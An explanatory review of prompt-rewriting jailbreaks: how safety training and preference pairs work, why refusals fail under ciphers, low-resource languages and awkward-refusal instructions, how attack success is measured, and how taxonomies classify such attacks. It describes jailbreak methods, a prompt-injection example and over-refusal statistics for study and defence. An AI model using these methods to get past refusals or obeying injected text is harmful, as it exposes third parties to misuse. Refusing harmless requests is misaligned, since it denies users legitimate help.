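# Prompt rewriting jailbreaks and gaps in the coverage of language model safety training

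## Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers who turn these models into assistants also train them to refuse certain harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. A jailbreak is a modified request that gets a model to give what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt rewriting is a class of jailbreak that keeps the meaning of a request but changes its form, such as its language, notation or style.

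Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples. No set of examples covers every way to phrase a request, so a model's response to a phrasing outside the set depends on how well its refusal training generalizes.

### From pretraining to refusal

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer gathers a large body of text and uses an optimisation procedure to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each next token, a word or a fragment of a word. This stage does not involve refusal training. Most developers don't publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the model family of that name. A pretrained model can continue text in any language or notation that appeared often enough in its training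 data, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, as in an exam paper.

Instruction training teaches a model to respond to prompts. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses, using the same procedure as in pretraining. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, often happens in the same pass, with harmful prompts paired with refusals. Ettinger and colleagues list about 2.27 million examples for the smaller of the two Olmo 3 "Think" models. About 90,000 of them, or 4%, come from three safety collections, while a third come from a single collection of mathematics problems.

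*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites Bianchi and colleagues (2023) for the estimate that making about 5% of the training examples refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. That figure is an average over the prompts tested, so it doesn't show how a model responds to kinds of requests that nobody tested.

The leading commercial laboratories describe the same sequence with fewer numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes pretraining, then "post-training" towards the behaviour the company wants, and mentions paid workers who help by choosing between responses. The data mix is proprietary, so outsiders cannot work out its proportions as they can for Olmo 3.

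### Preference pairs

Developers also train the model on those choices between responses. Each choice forms a preference pair: a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Unlike an example response, the pair shows the model what to avoid as well as what to write. In the older method, the developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict which response people will prefer, then adjusts the language model by reinforcement learning until its responses score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on the pairs directly, without a reward model, and many developers now do so.

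In a harmless example, a streaming service wants an assistant that never gives away how a film ends. One of its training pairs has the prompt "How does the film end?", with a polite refusal as the preferred response and a summary of the last scene as the rejected one. The procedure computes each response's probability under the model being trained and compares it with the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage began. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the refusal more probable and the summary less probable.

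The method gives a pair less weight as the model learns from it. In the simplest setting, the weight is 1/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the refusal's probability has changed since the start of training, divided by the same factor for the summary. At the outset the model and its frozen copy are identical, so r is 1 and the weight is one half. If the refusal later becomes twice as probable as it was and the summary half as probable, r is 4 and the weight drops to one fifth. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

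Because the same parameters produce every response, the shift also affects responses to prompts outside the data. The streaming service relies on this to get a refusal for "What happens in the last scene?" as well, and it will probably get one. But the pair doesn't determine how far the effect extends.

Developers build preference pairs in different ways, and the method can affect how the trained model behaves. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose developers sampled four responses to each safety prompt. A second model, called a judge, assessed how harmful each response was and scored it from 1 to 5. The developers used the best response as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one, provided that the best scored above 3 and the two scores differed by at least one point. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people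 with refusals that the model itself had produced under instruction. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them raised its refusal rate and damaged other abilities, so the developers used the model's own refusals.

In preference training, a model learns only from the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained a model on pairs in Hausa, a West African language. Adding 7,000 machine-translated examples to 3,000 that people had corrected did not change how often the model wrongly refused after preference training. They attribute this to the added pairs contrasting one safe response with another, which gave the model little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe. Olmo 3's preference data may have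 a similar limitation. About 12,000 of its 200,000 prompts concern safety, but the preferred response always comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so a given pair does not necessarily contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

### Over-refusal

Safety training can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to harmless cues that appear alongside harmful requests in the training data, which the model learns to associate with refusal. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" look alarming in a safety dataset, but people who work with databases use them routinely.

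In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 models with downloadable weights refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. Most of the models were small and are now a few generations old. They refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and over-refusal was almost uncorrelated with harmful compliance (r = −0.03). The model with the highest over-refusal rate still gave unsafe responses to 11.70% of harmful prompts, whereas Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. A refusal rate on its own is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned which requests are harmful.

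### Training distributions and long tails

Both kinds of error are related to what the training examples contain. A training distribution is the mix of inputs a model learns from, including which kinds occur and how often. In language data, this mix is usually uneven. For example, a set of 1,000 safety examples might have 900 in plain English, 60 in Spanish, and 40 spread across 30 other languages and styles, with one or two examples each. Those 30 form the long tail, which is the many kinds of input that are each rare. Other forms have no examples at all. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the examples a model trained on. An underrepresented form is a language, notation or style that is rare or missing in safety training data.

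A model's behaviour is less certain on forms of question that are rare in or absent from its training data, because training minimises an average error over the examples. A form with one example in a thousand barely affects that average, and a form with none does not affect it at all. Many different parameter settings can fit the same examples equally well but produce different behaviour on other inputs. If every question in the streaming service's data contains the English word "end", a model that refuses questions about endings and a model that refuses questions containing "end" will get the same score, and only a question outside the data can distinguish them.

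The evidence supports the claim that safety training is not guaranteed to generalize to rewritten prompts, but not the stronger claim that it generalizes badly. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on 200 harmful requests in English and on translated variants in dozens of languages. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of the English requests and to 0.4% of the translated ones on average. For Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the rate rose from zero to 13.7%. Refusal carried over almost completely in Qwen but only partly in Olmo, a difference that could not have been predicted from the English scores.

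Coverage is how well the safety examples represent the requests that a model can understand. Some gaps in coverage arise because nobody thought of a particular form of request, and others arise from how the data is produced. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) points out that a developer who generates refusals automatically keeps only those that pass a check. If the generator never produces an acceptable refusal for a harmful prompt, that prompt drops out of the data unless someone fixes the omission.

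### What counts as a jailbreak

The usual definition of a jailbreak attack comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The attacker takes a prompt that asks for restricted behaviour, which is behaviour the model was trained to avoid, and submits a modified version to try to get an on-topic response to the original. Wei and colleagues sort the outcomes into three classes. If somebody rewords the question about the film, the assistant may refuse, or it may reveal the ending, in which case the attack succeeds. It may also misread the question and describe some other film, which they label unclear. They did not grade how accurate or useful an on-topic response was, a choice that later researchers have revisited.

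Wei and colleagues also observed that pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, which leaves models with abilities that safety training did not cover. They called the resulting failure mismatched generalization.

Prompt injection is often reported alongside jailbreaks, but the troublesome text comes from a third party rather than the user. For example, a user asks an assistant to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page contains a hidden line instructing any AI that reads it to recommend that hotel. The user has asked for nothing improper and is the victim. A model can improve on one weakness while getting worse on the other, so it makes sense to test for them separately, as Anthropic does. Its System Card reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, but gave undesirable responses to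 single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Someone who can fine-tune a model can train it on data that undoes its refusals, instead of rewriting the request. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts this as an attack too, but places it among those that need access to the model's internals, whereas prompt rewriting needs only the ability to send a message. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. The survey cites experiments in which further training on mostly harmless data had this effect.

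### Attack success rate

Researchers summarise a test of this kind by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Suppose a tester has 50 questions about film endings that an assistant is meant to refuse. The assistant answers 1 of them (2%) when they are asked plainly and 10 when they are reworded, so the attack success rate is 20%. Both rates are needed because a model may already answer some restricted requests without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, pairs the two measurements for this reason.

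Suppose the tester now sends each of the 50 reworded questions three times, and 24 of the 150 responses, spread across 16 questions, give an ending away. The same assistant then has a rate of 16% if one counts responses, as the MLCommons benchmark does, and 32% if one counts questions that yielded at least one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published work reports both single-try and best-of-many figures under the same name, sometimes in the same comparison. The choice of judge matters at least as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, got 96.0% or 2.7% for one type of attack, depending on which automatic evaluator scored it. Rates from different studies are therefore rarely directly comparable.

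### Who has a stake

Developers want a model to refuse the requests it should and few others. Over-refusal drives away users with legitimate questions, and jailbreaks expose a company to blame and, increasingly, to scrutiny from regulators. Anthropic's System Card lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

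Misuse of the model can harm people who never use it, such as the targets of fraud or harassment campaigns. Among the most severe risks, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. For this risk, the company supplements refusals with additional safeguards in the general-access version.

Gaps in safety training also affect ordinary users, though this is easier to overlook. Someone who writes in Hausa or a regional dialect is writing as they normally do, not trying to get past a refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues observe that open safety data is mostly English and conclude that users of low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) get the least protection.

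The Hausa experiment shows how a perfect refusal rate can hide a model's poor command of a language. Lemofouet and colleagues put the number of Hausa speakers at more than 200 million. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, 500 harmful prompts in Hausa before any training in the language, and it refused every one. But the judge model rated the language of 96.2% of those refusals as poor, and on harmless Hausa prompts the model scored about 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness. It could barely use Hausa, so it could do little harm in it. After training on the 3,000 corrected example responses, it refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Preference pairs reduced this to 11.0%, but the Hausa in its refusals was about as poor as before. None of the five versions they tested was safe, helpful and fluent at once.

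## Why a learned refusal can fail when the wording changes

The Hausa experiment suggests that rewording a request gets past a refusal only when the model understands the new form but its training to refuse does not carry over to that form. This is mismatched generalization, one of two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed for why jailbreaks work. The other is competing objectives, a conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests that a prompt can intensify. Prompt rewriting depends mainly on mismatched generalization, while many of the jailbreaks that people shared online in early 2023 relied on competing objectives.

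### Competing objectives

A developer adjusts one set of parameters to make a model predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals sometimes conflict. Suppose a customer of the streaming service writes, "Does the hero survive? Answer in one word." The assistant has learned to follow instructions about length and to refuse questions about endings politely, in a sentence or two. Its usual refusal would be too long here. "Sorry" would satisfy both demands, but if the training data contained no refusal that short, the model may give it a lower probability than "yes".

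The conflict appears in the objective used in reinforcement learning from preferences. The developer maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Under this objective, the best achievable model gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(score/β).

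As an invented example, suppose the reward for the polite refusal is 5β higher than for a summary of the ending. Training then multiplies the odds of refusal by e⁵, or about 148. For a plain question, the summary might be 20 times as probable as the refusal in the starting model. After training, the refusal is about 7 times as probable as the summary. Now suppose an added instruction makes a refusal so awkward that the summary is 1,000 times as probable in the starting model. After the same training, the summary is still about 7 times as probable as the refusal. The reward for refusing is the same in both cases, but in the second it is too small to overcome the starting odds.

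Wei and colleagues therefore argue that the trade-off is inherent in the method. The training objective for InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built, included this penalty and a term that rewarded continuing to predict pretraining text well. Wei and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. When they added instructions that made a refusal awkward, GPT-4 answered a quarter of their harmful requests, compared with 3% without them. When they reversed the instructions to invite a refusal, it answered none. The two versions were similar in length and layout, so the prompt's unusual appearance alone could not explain the difference.

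### Mismatched generalization

Rewriting puts no such pressure on the response. Suppose all of the streaming service's preference pairs are in English, and a customer asks in Welsh how the film ends. The model saw enough Welsh in pretraining to understand the question, and the habit of following instructions that it learned in instruction training carries over to Welsh. Safety training included no Welsh, so it never directly taught the model to refuse this question, and the model gives away the ending.

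After pretraining, developers teach a model both to follow instructions and to refuse, using far fewer examples than in pretraining, so it isn't obvious why only instruction following should carry over to new wording. One likely reason is that the model learns to answer by default and to refuse only when it recognises certain features of a request, since refusals make up a few percent of its instruction examples. If those features depend partly on English wording, a harmful question in Welsh can lack them, and the model then answers it. This account goes beyond what Wei and colleagues established. They could not inspect the training data of the commercial models they studied, and they acknowledged that they had only indirect confirmation of their hypotheses.

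A model answers a harmful request when it understands the request and does not refuse it. Let u be the share of requests in a given form, such as a language, that the model understands, and s the share of the harmful ones it understands that it refuses. The share of harmful requests it answers is then u × (1 − s). With invented values, this share is 1% in English (u = 1, s = 0.99), 36% in Welsh (u = 0.9, s = 0.6), and 5% in a language the model has hardly seen (u = 0.05, s = 0). The risk is greatest in forms that the model understands well but for which its developer has supplied few examples of refusals.

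Both explanations can apply to the same prompt. A rewritten request that also asks for an answer in an unusual format may both fall outside the model's safety training and make the standard refusal awkward. Several of the methods that Wei and colleagues tested were designed to combine the two effects.

### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested three commercial models that were new in spring 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. These models are long out of date, but the results are still of interest for what they suggest about the causes of failure.

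The researchers assembled two sets of harmful requests. The first had 32, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records people's attempts to provoke bad behaviour so that the company can correct it. Developers had used examples like these to inform safety training, so models should have been likely to refuse them. For the second set, GPT-4 generated candidates, and the researchers kept 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data, so they could not have designed their methods around it.

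The researchers tested 30 conditions on the first set of 32 requests, including one that left each request unchanged. They then tested the three most successful methods on the second set, which had 317 held-out requests. They labelled more than 5,000 responses by hand. When requests from the first set were unchanged, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered one of the 32 (3%), and Claude v1.3 answered none. Each simple method worked on only a fraction of these requests, but for every request and each of the three models, at least one method succeeded. On the second set, at least one of the three methods succeeded for 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3.

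The study's best-known result is success on over 96% of the requests tested. The attacker could try several methods and needed only one to work, so this is not the success rate of a single change of wording. The methods drew on both competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Claude v1.3 resisted every jailbreak method based on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful requests of that kind. It also over-refused, rejecting a harmless control request presented in the same way. But the training did not protect it against other methods, and an attacker free to choose among all the methods succeeded on every request in the first set.

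### Whether scale helps

In 2023 Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not enable models to recognise a harmful request in any wording, even though larger models trained on more data are better at most things. In their view, competing objectives come from what the training procedure optimises, which stays the same as models get larger. Mismatched generalization could even get worse, because a larger model can understand requests in more forms, and the safety data does not automatically expand to cover them.

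Their evidence was a comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. When requests arrived in a common computer encoding, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were unclear, and it could not follow a harmless request in that encoding either. Its inability to read the encoding had protected it. GPT-4 gave no unclear responses to the same prompts. It refused about two thirds of the harmful requests and answered the rest. In terms of the formula, u had risen from almost nothing to nearly 1, while s had not risen as much. Some of the role-play methods worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, so the larger model was not more vulnerable to every method.

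Two models from one company are weak evidence for a claim about scale, particularly as they differed in safety training as well as in size. The argument also depends on how s changes as u rises. If getting better at Welsh also makes a model better at matching a Welsh question to its English equivalent, s could rise too, with no new Welsh examples. This is compatible with Neuwinger and colleagues' finding that Qwen3.5-27B refused translated requests about as reliably as English ones. The argument still supports the more modest claim that scale does not guarantee that refusals will extend as far as abilities do, since nothing in the training objective requires it.

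Wei and colleagues concluded from this that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, if the streaming service uses a separate filter to check requests before its assistant receives them, and the filter handles only English while the assistant also handles Welsh, the filter can't detect that a Welsh question is about the ending. Human reviewers have the same difficulty with text they can't read, so a developer who relies on them to label training data will tend to leave out the forms that only the model understands.

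On this argument, safety mechanisms need to be as capable as the model itself, but that isn't sufficient. GPT-4 could evidently read the encoded requests, since it answered some of them, so it had the ability a safety mechanism would have needed to recognise them. Its training had not reliably connected that ability to refusal. Wei and colleagues suggested that fully resolving competing objectives might require developers to bring human values into pretraining, instead of adding safety at the end.

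### Average and worst-case failure

A model's refusals can fail often on a rare form of request with almost no effect on the developer's test results. Suppose that 99.9% of the requests a model receives are in an ordinary form, and that its refusals fail on 1% of the harmful ones. The other 0.1% are in a rare form, on which refusals fail 40% of the time. If harmful requests are divided between the forms in the same proportions, the average failure rate is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40%, or about 1.04%. But an attacker can use the rare form every time, and the failure rate for those requests is 40%.

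The average is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. Halving the failure rate on ordinary requests lowers the average from 1.04% to 0.54%, but a person using the rare form still succeeds 40% of the time. Cutting the rare form's failure rate from 40% to 1% lowers the average only to 1.00%, a change that most tests would miss. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none in the rare form, so a developer who wants to know about that form has to test it separately.

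The true worst case is harder to measure than the average. A tester can report the highest failure rate among a list of forms, but a form that nobody has thought of may be worse. An attacker can also respond to whatever the developer does. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern in earlier kinds of machine learning model, which small, deliberate changes to an input could push into errors. Researchers proposed one defence after another, and new attacks that adapted to each defence limited its effect. Jailbreaks draw out something the model can do instead of causing a mistake, but attackers who use them can also adapt to defences.

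### Whether abilities carry over better than refusals

The mismatched generalization explanation depends on the premise that rewording a prompt disrupts a model's refusals more than its abilities. Rewording can also disrupt those abilities, even in the best current models.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The questions come in 136 families of four that share the same underlying logic but vary in wording, objects or layout. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 times out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the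 stricter family measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they had the abilities but did not apply them every time.

Requiring 16 correct answers in a row would lower almost any score, so some drop from 97% is expected. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time, and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right for only about 61% of families. The actual figure is about 86%, which means that the errors cluster. The best models get all 16 right for most families and go wrong repeatedly on a few.

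The result may also be a poor measure of how well ability survives rewording in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once, so the exam is harder than an ordinary set of easy questions. Most of the questions also include images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports 316 with images and 228 with text alone. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, which has little to do with whether a model can follow a request in unfamiliar text.

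Refusals also vary when the wording stays the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one kind of response. Even at the lowest temperature, where a model should in principle repeat itself, 5% to 12% did, though some of this was inconsistency in the judge. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied by far the most, while responses to requests about self-harm varied very little, so much of the variation probably comes from cases where it is unclear what the model should do.

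If a model refuses a plain request once and then answers a reworded version once, the difference may be due to random variation rather than the rewording. A tester needs repeated responses to both versions, or enough requests for chance to average out. Wei and colleagues set the temperature to zero to reduce this variation, and the models rarely answered their unchanged requests, so chance is unlikely to explain their main results. It could explain some of the smaller differences between their methods, which were often only one or two responses out of 32.

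Larsen also looked for features that predict an unstable request. Requests with obviously alarming words received somewhat more consistent responses, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.18). A simple classifier using only surface features, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, identified unstable requests moderately well. These results fit the idea that refusal depends partly on surface cues, which a change of form can remove, but Larsen calls this analysis exploratory, and it does not show that the wording caused the instability.

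Rewriting works if there is some form in which a model still understands most requests but refuses noticeably fewer of the harmful ones. The model can lose some ability in that form and still be useful. An assistant that misreads one Welsh question in ten is still a usable Welsh assistant, and a customer who gets a confused response can ask again. A proper test measures ability and refusal on the same altered text. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* and found that models able to work with the altered text often kept much of their ability, while harmful answers rose far more sharply.

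The gap is not inevitable, however. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes safety training that taught agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, to respect limits on what they had permission to do. On 24 new tasks, the training reduced profitable violations of those limits across equivalent wordings of the permission. It also worked when the rule changed from one overall allowance to a separate allowance for each account, and the agents used wider permissions when they were given them. They seem to have learned something about authorisation itself, beyond the phrases that expressed it in training. But these tests used rewordings in a setting close to the training data, which is a milder test than an unfamiliar language or notation.

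*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe example agent. On the training tasks, the average error was 1.38 for the safe agent and 1.00 for the unsafe one, a difference within the variation between runs. On new tasks, the safe agent was considerably harder to imitate, so a low training error did not show that the safe behaviour would carry over. The experiments changed the task rather than the wording, so they apply to prompt rewriting only by analogy.

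## The classification into encoded, linguistic and genetic rewriting

In their 2024 survey of jailbreaks, Yi and colleagues call one class of attack "prompt rewriting" and divide it into ciphers, low-resource languages and genetic algorithms. Most later taxonomies keep ciphers and languages together but put genetic algorithms elsewhere, and there are good reasons to follow them.

### The 2024 scheme

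In their survey, Yi and colleagues first divide attacks by the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker can inspect or change a model's internals, such as its parameters or the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. A black-box attacker can only send messages and read the replies. Yi and colleagues sort black-box attacks into three groups. In template completion, the attacker places a request inside a ready-made text, such as a fictional scenario or a series of examples. In prompt rewriting, the attacker changes the form of the request itself. In generation by another model, a second language model writes or refines the prompts.

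The argument for treating prompt rewriting as a separate class is based on gaps in training coverage. Yi and colleagues observe that some kinds of text are underrepresented in pretraining or in safety training, and that attackers can look for requests among them. Only the gaps in safety training help an attacker, though, because mismatched generalization requires the model to understand the form of the request.

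A cipher, in the survey's broad sense, is a notation that disguises the ordinary wording of a request but can still be interpreted by the model. The class includes standard computer encodings, codes meant for secrecy, and requests broken into pieces for the model to reassemble.

An attacker can also translate the request into a low-resource language, where anyone who speaks the language can still read it. Yi and colleagues expect this to work because safety mechanisms rely mainly on English data.

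A genetic algorithm is a search procedure modelled loosely on evolution. It keeps a pool of candidate wordings, changes them, scores the results and carries the best into the next round. The person running it doesn't need to know in advance what kind of wording will work.

### Forms of text and ways of searching

Ciphers and low-resource languages are kinds of text, whereas a genetic algorithm is a way of finding text. One prompt can therefore belong to two classes, which can distort a count of prompts by class.

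Suppose the streaming service collects 20 reworded questions that got its assistant to give away an ending. Twelve are in Welsh and eight are in a simple code. A genetic algorithm found nine of the 20, five in Welsh and four in code. If each prompt gets one label and "genetic" takes priority, the service records seven Welsh prompts, four coded ones and nine genetic ones. It will then underestimate how many failures adding Welsh refusals to its training data might fix. Using separate columns for each prompt's form and how it was found avoids the problem.

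The survey's summary defines prompt rewriting as putting a prompt into other natural or non-natural languages. This covers translation and ciphers but not genetic search, so the definition doesn't fit all three classes. Yi and colleagues present genetic algorithms as a way to construct "peculiar prompts", yet they also report genetic methods whose output is fluent enough to get past filters that reject improbable text. A fluent prompt may still be unlike anything in the safety data, but that has to be shown for the prompt itself and can't be inferred from the use of a genetic algorithm.

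Genetic search also fits poorly in the scheme's black-box category. One method in this class scores candidates by the probability the model assigns to a given response, which an attacker who sees only replies usually can't calculate. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) lists two of the survey's genetic methods as white-box attacks.

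MLCommons (2026), the industry body behind the jailbreak benchmark mentioned earlier, has since published design rules for taxonomies. Each example should belong to exactly one lowest-level category, and categories should be split by a consistent rule at every level. The 2024 scheme breaks both rules because it splits prompt rewriting partly by the form of the text and partly by the search method.

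The case for one category per example is weaker than the case for consistent splitting. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), reviewed 272 papers and gave each method every label that applied, because a single label would conceal combinations. Combinations seem to be common. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in another *SoK*, classified 4,663 attack templates from 13 public benchmarks, mostly of prompt injection, and only 38.3% fell into a single class. A benchmark that has to count every prompt once needs a rule for choosing between categories, but using such a rule to describe how attacks work loses information.

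### Sorting by cause

Wei and colleagues classify jailbreaks by why the refusal fails, which is either competing objectives or mismatched generalization. They group ciphers and low-resource languages together under mismatched generalization, whereas the 2024 scheme separates them. Genetic search doesn't belong to a single category, because the prompt it finds can work for either reason.

Later taxonomies based on Wei and colleagues' two causes have had to place search outside them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the two causes to divide manual methods and puts search in a separate category of optimisation-based attacks. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness, and place genetic search there. In their account, mismatched generalization occurs where the safety data has no examples from a region of possible requests, and lack of robustness occurs where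 it has too few.

This distinction is a matter of degree, and it is hard to draw without seeing the training data. NIST treats replacing words with synonyms as mismatched generalization, while Peláez-González and colleagues discuss it under robustness. Either classification could be right for a particular model.

Mismatched generalization is also broader than prompt rewriting. Peláez-González and colleagues include attacks that present text as an image, and attacks that leave the request unchanged but alter the settings that control how a model chooses its next token. Classifying an attack by its cause requires a hypothesis about the model, which needs an experiment to support it. The form of a prompt is usually visible to anyone who reads it, so form is the more practical basis for sorting a large collection.

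### Seven families of mechanism

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort jailbreaks into seven families by how the prompt works on the model. Encodings, low-resource languages and paraphrases belong to the encoding and obfuscation family. The other families cover methods such as impersonation and persuasion. Genetic algorithms appear only in an appendix on automated procedures, which the researchers call "orthogonal" to the families. On this view, a prompt can be classified by its mechanism whether a person or a program wrote it.

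The researchers did not fully follow this principle when they labelled data. They asked 48 master's students to attack a small Italian-language model and collected 1,364 conversations. In 51 of these, the students relied mainly on triggers that earlier researchers had found automatically. The researchers labelled those conversations "automatic attacks" instead of assigning them to a family, so, as in the Welsh example, the labels don't show which mechanisms the triggers used.

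Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether a taxonomy helps a model detect jailbreak attempts. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations that had ended in a successful jailbreak and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. Thirteen conversations changed from missed to detected, and two changed the other way. But every conversation in the test was a real attempt, so a model that was simply more likely to answer yes would also have scored better. The researchers did not try a rival taxonomy, so the gain may come from having any list of techniques to look for.

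Other taxonomies use different categories but mostly separate genetic search from ciphers and languages. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each attack to one of seven types by its dominant mechanism. It places ciphers and multilingual attacks together in a type for attacks that exploit flaws in particular models, and divides the genetic methods between two other types. *BELLS-O*, a 2026 benchmark of the filters that developers place around models, has one category for encodings and low-resource languages. It leaves out prompts generated by optimisation or by an attacking model because they are tied to the model used to find them.

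| Taxonomy | Main basis for sorting | Ciphers and low-resource languages | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Attacker's access, then method | Two classes of prompt rewriting | Another class of prompt rewriting |
| Wei and colleagues | Cause of failure | Mismatched generalization | No fixed place |
| NIST | Method, then cause | Mismatched generalization | Optimisation-based attacks |
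| Peláez-González and colleagues | Cause of failure | Mismatched generalization | Lack of robustness |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Mechanism of the prompt | Encoding and obfuscation | Outside the families |
| Hong and colleagues | Attacker's access, then method | Obfuscation and encoding | Black-box optimisation |
| Xu and colleagues | Dominant mechanism | Flaws in particular models | Divided between two types |
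| Damianakis and Psounis | How the text is built | Obfuscation | Outside the taxonomy |

Taxonomies often mix different kinds of category, as the 2024 survey does. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels, which had 1,488 categories between them. Of these, 779 described how an attack's text is built, while the other 709 concerned something else, such as the attacker's goal, the route by which the text reaches the model or the search method.

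### Changes of style within English

The 2024 scheme has no class for changes of tense, register, genre or verse within ordinary English. A customer of the streaming service could ask how the film ended instead of how it ends, or put the question in a formal letter or a rhyme, without using a cipher or another language. If a genetic algorithm happened to produce one of these rewordings, it would be classified by the search method, not the style. Hong and colleagues include published attacks that use synonyms or set a request in the past, so changes within one language can also get past a refusal.

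This omission could mislead a developer who checks coverage by counting languages and notations. English would appear well covered even if nearly all the English examples were short, direct questions. A filter that looks for unfamiliar scripts or improbable strings of characters would find nothing to flag in a politely worded letter.

Taxonomies that include rewording or changes of time frame classify them differently. Giarrusso and colleagues group paraphrase with encodings. Damianakis and Psounis also treat rewording as obfuscation, but they group changes of time frame with fiction and role play, as changes to the situation the prompt describes. Hong and colleagues similarly put retrospective scenarios among ways of concealing intent.

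The disagreement arises because it is hard to decide when a new wording keeps the old meaning. "How did the film end?" and "How does the film end?" are requests for the same information. In other cases, changing to the past tense turns a request for instructions into a request for history, and a truthful answer to one may not answer the other. Only a change that leaves the request the same counts as prompt rewriting, so a tester has to judge the response against the original request.

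### Whether better language ability will help

Yi and colleagues suggest that these attacks may become easier for models to detect and prevent as models get better at handling many languages and non-natural notations, but they do not test this with an experiment. By contrast, Wei and colleagues warn that mismatched generalization could get worse as models improve.

Which of them is right depends on how quickly refusal improves relative to understanding. Suppose a model understands half the requests in some notation and refuses 60% of the harmful ones it understands. It then answers 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the harmful requests. If its successor understands 90%, it has to refuse about 78% of the harmful ones it understands to stay at 20%. The prediction holds only if the successor refuses a larger share than that.

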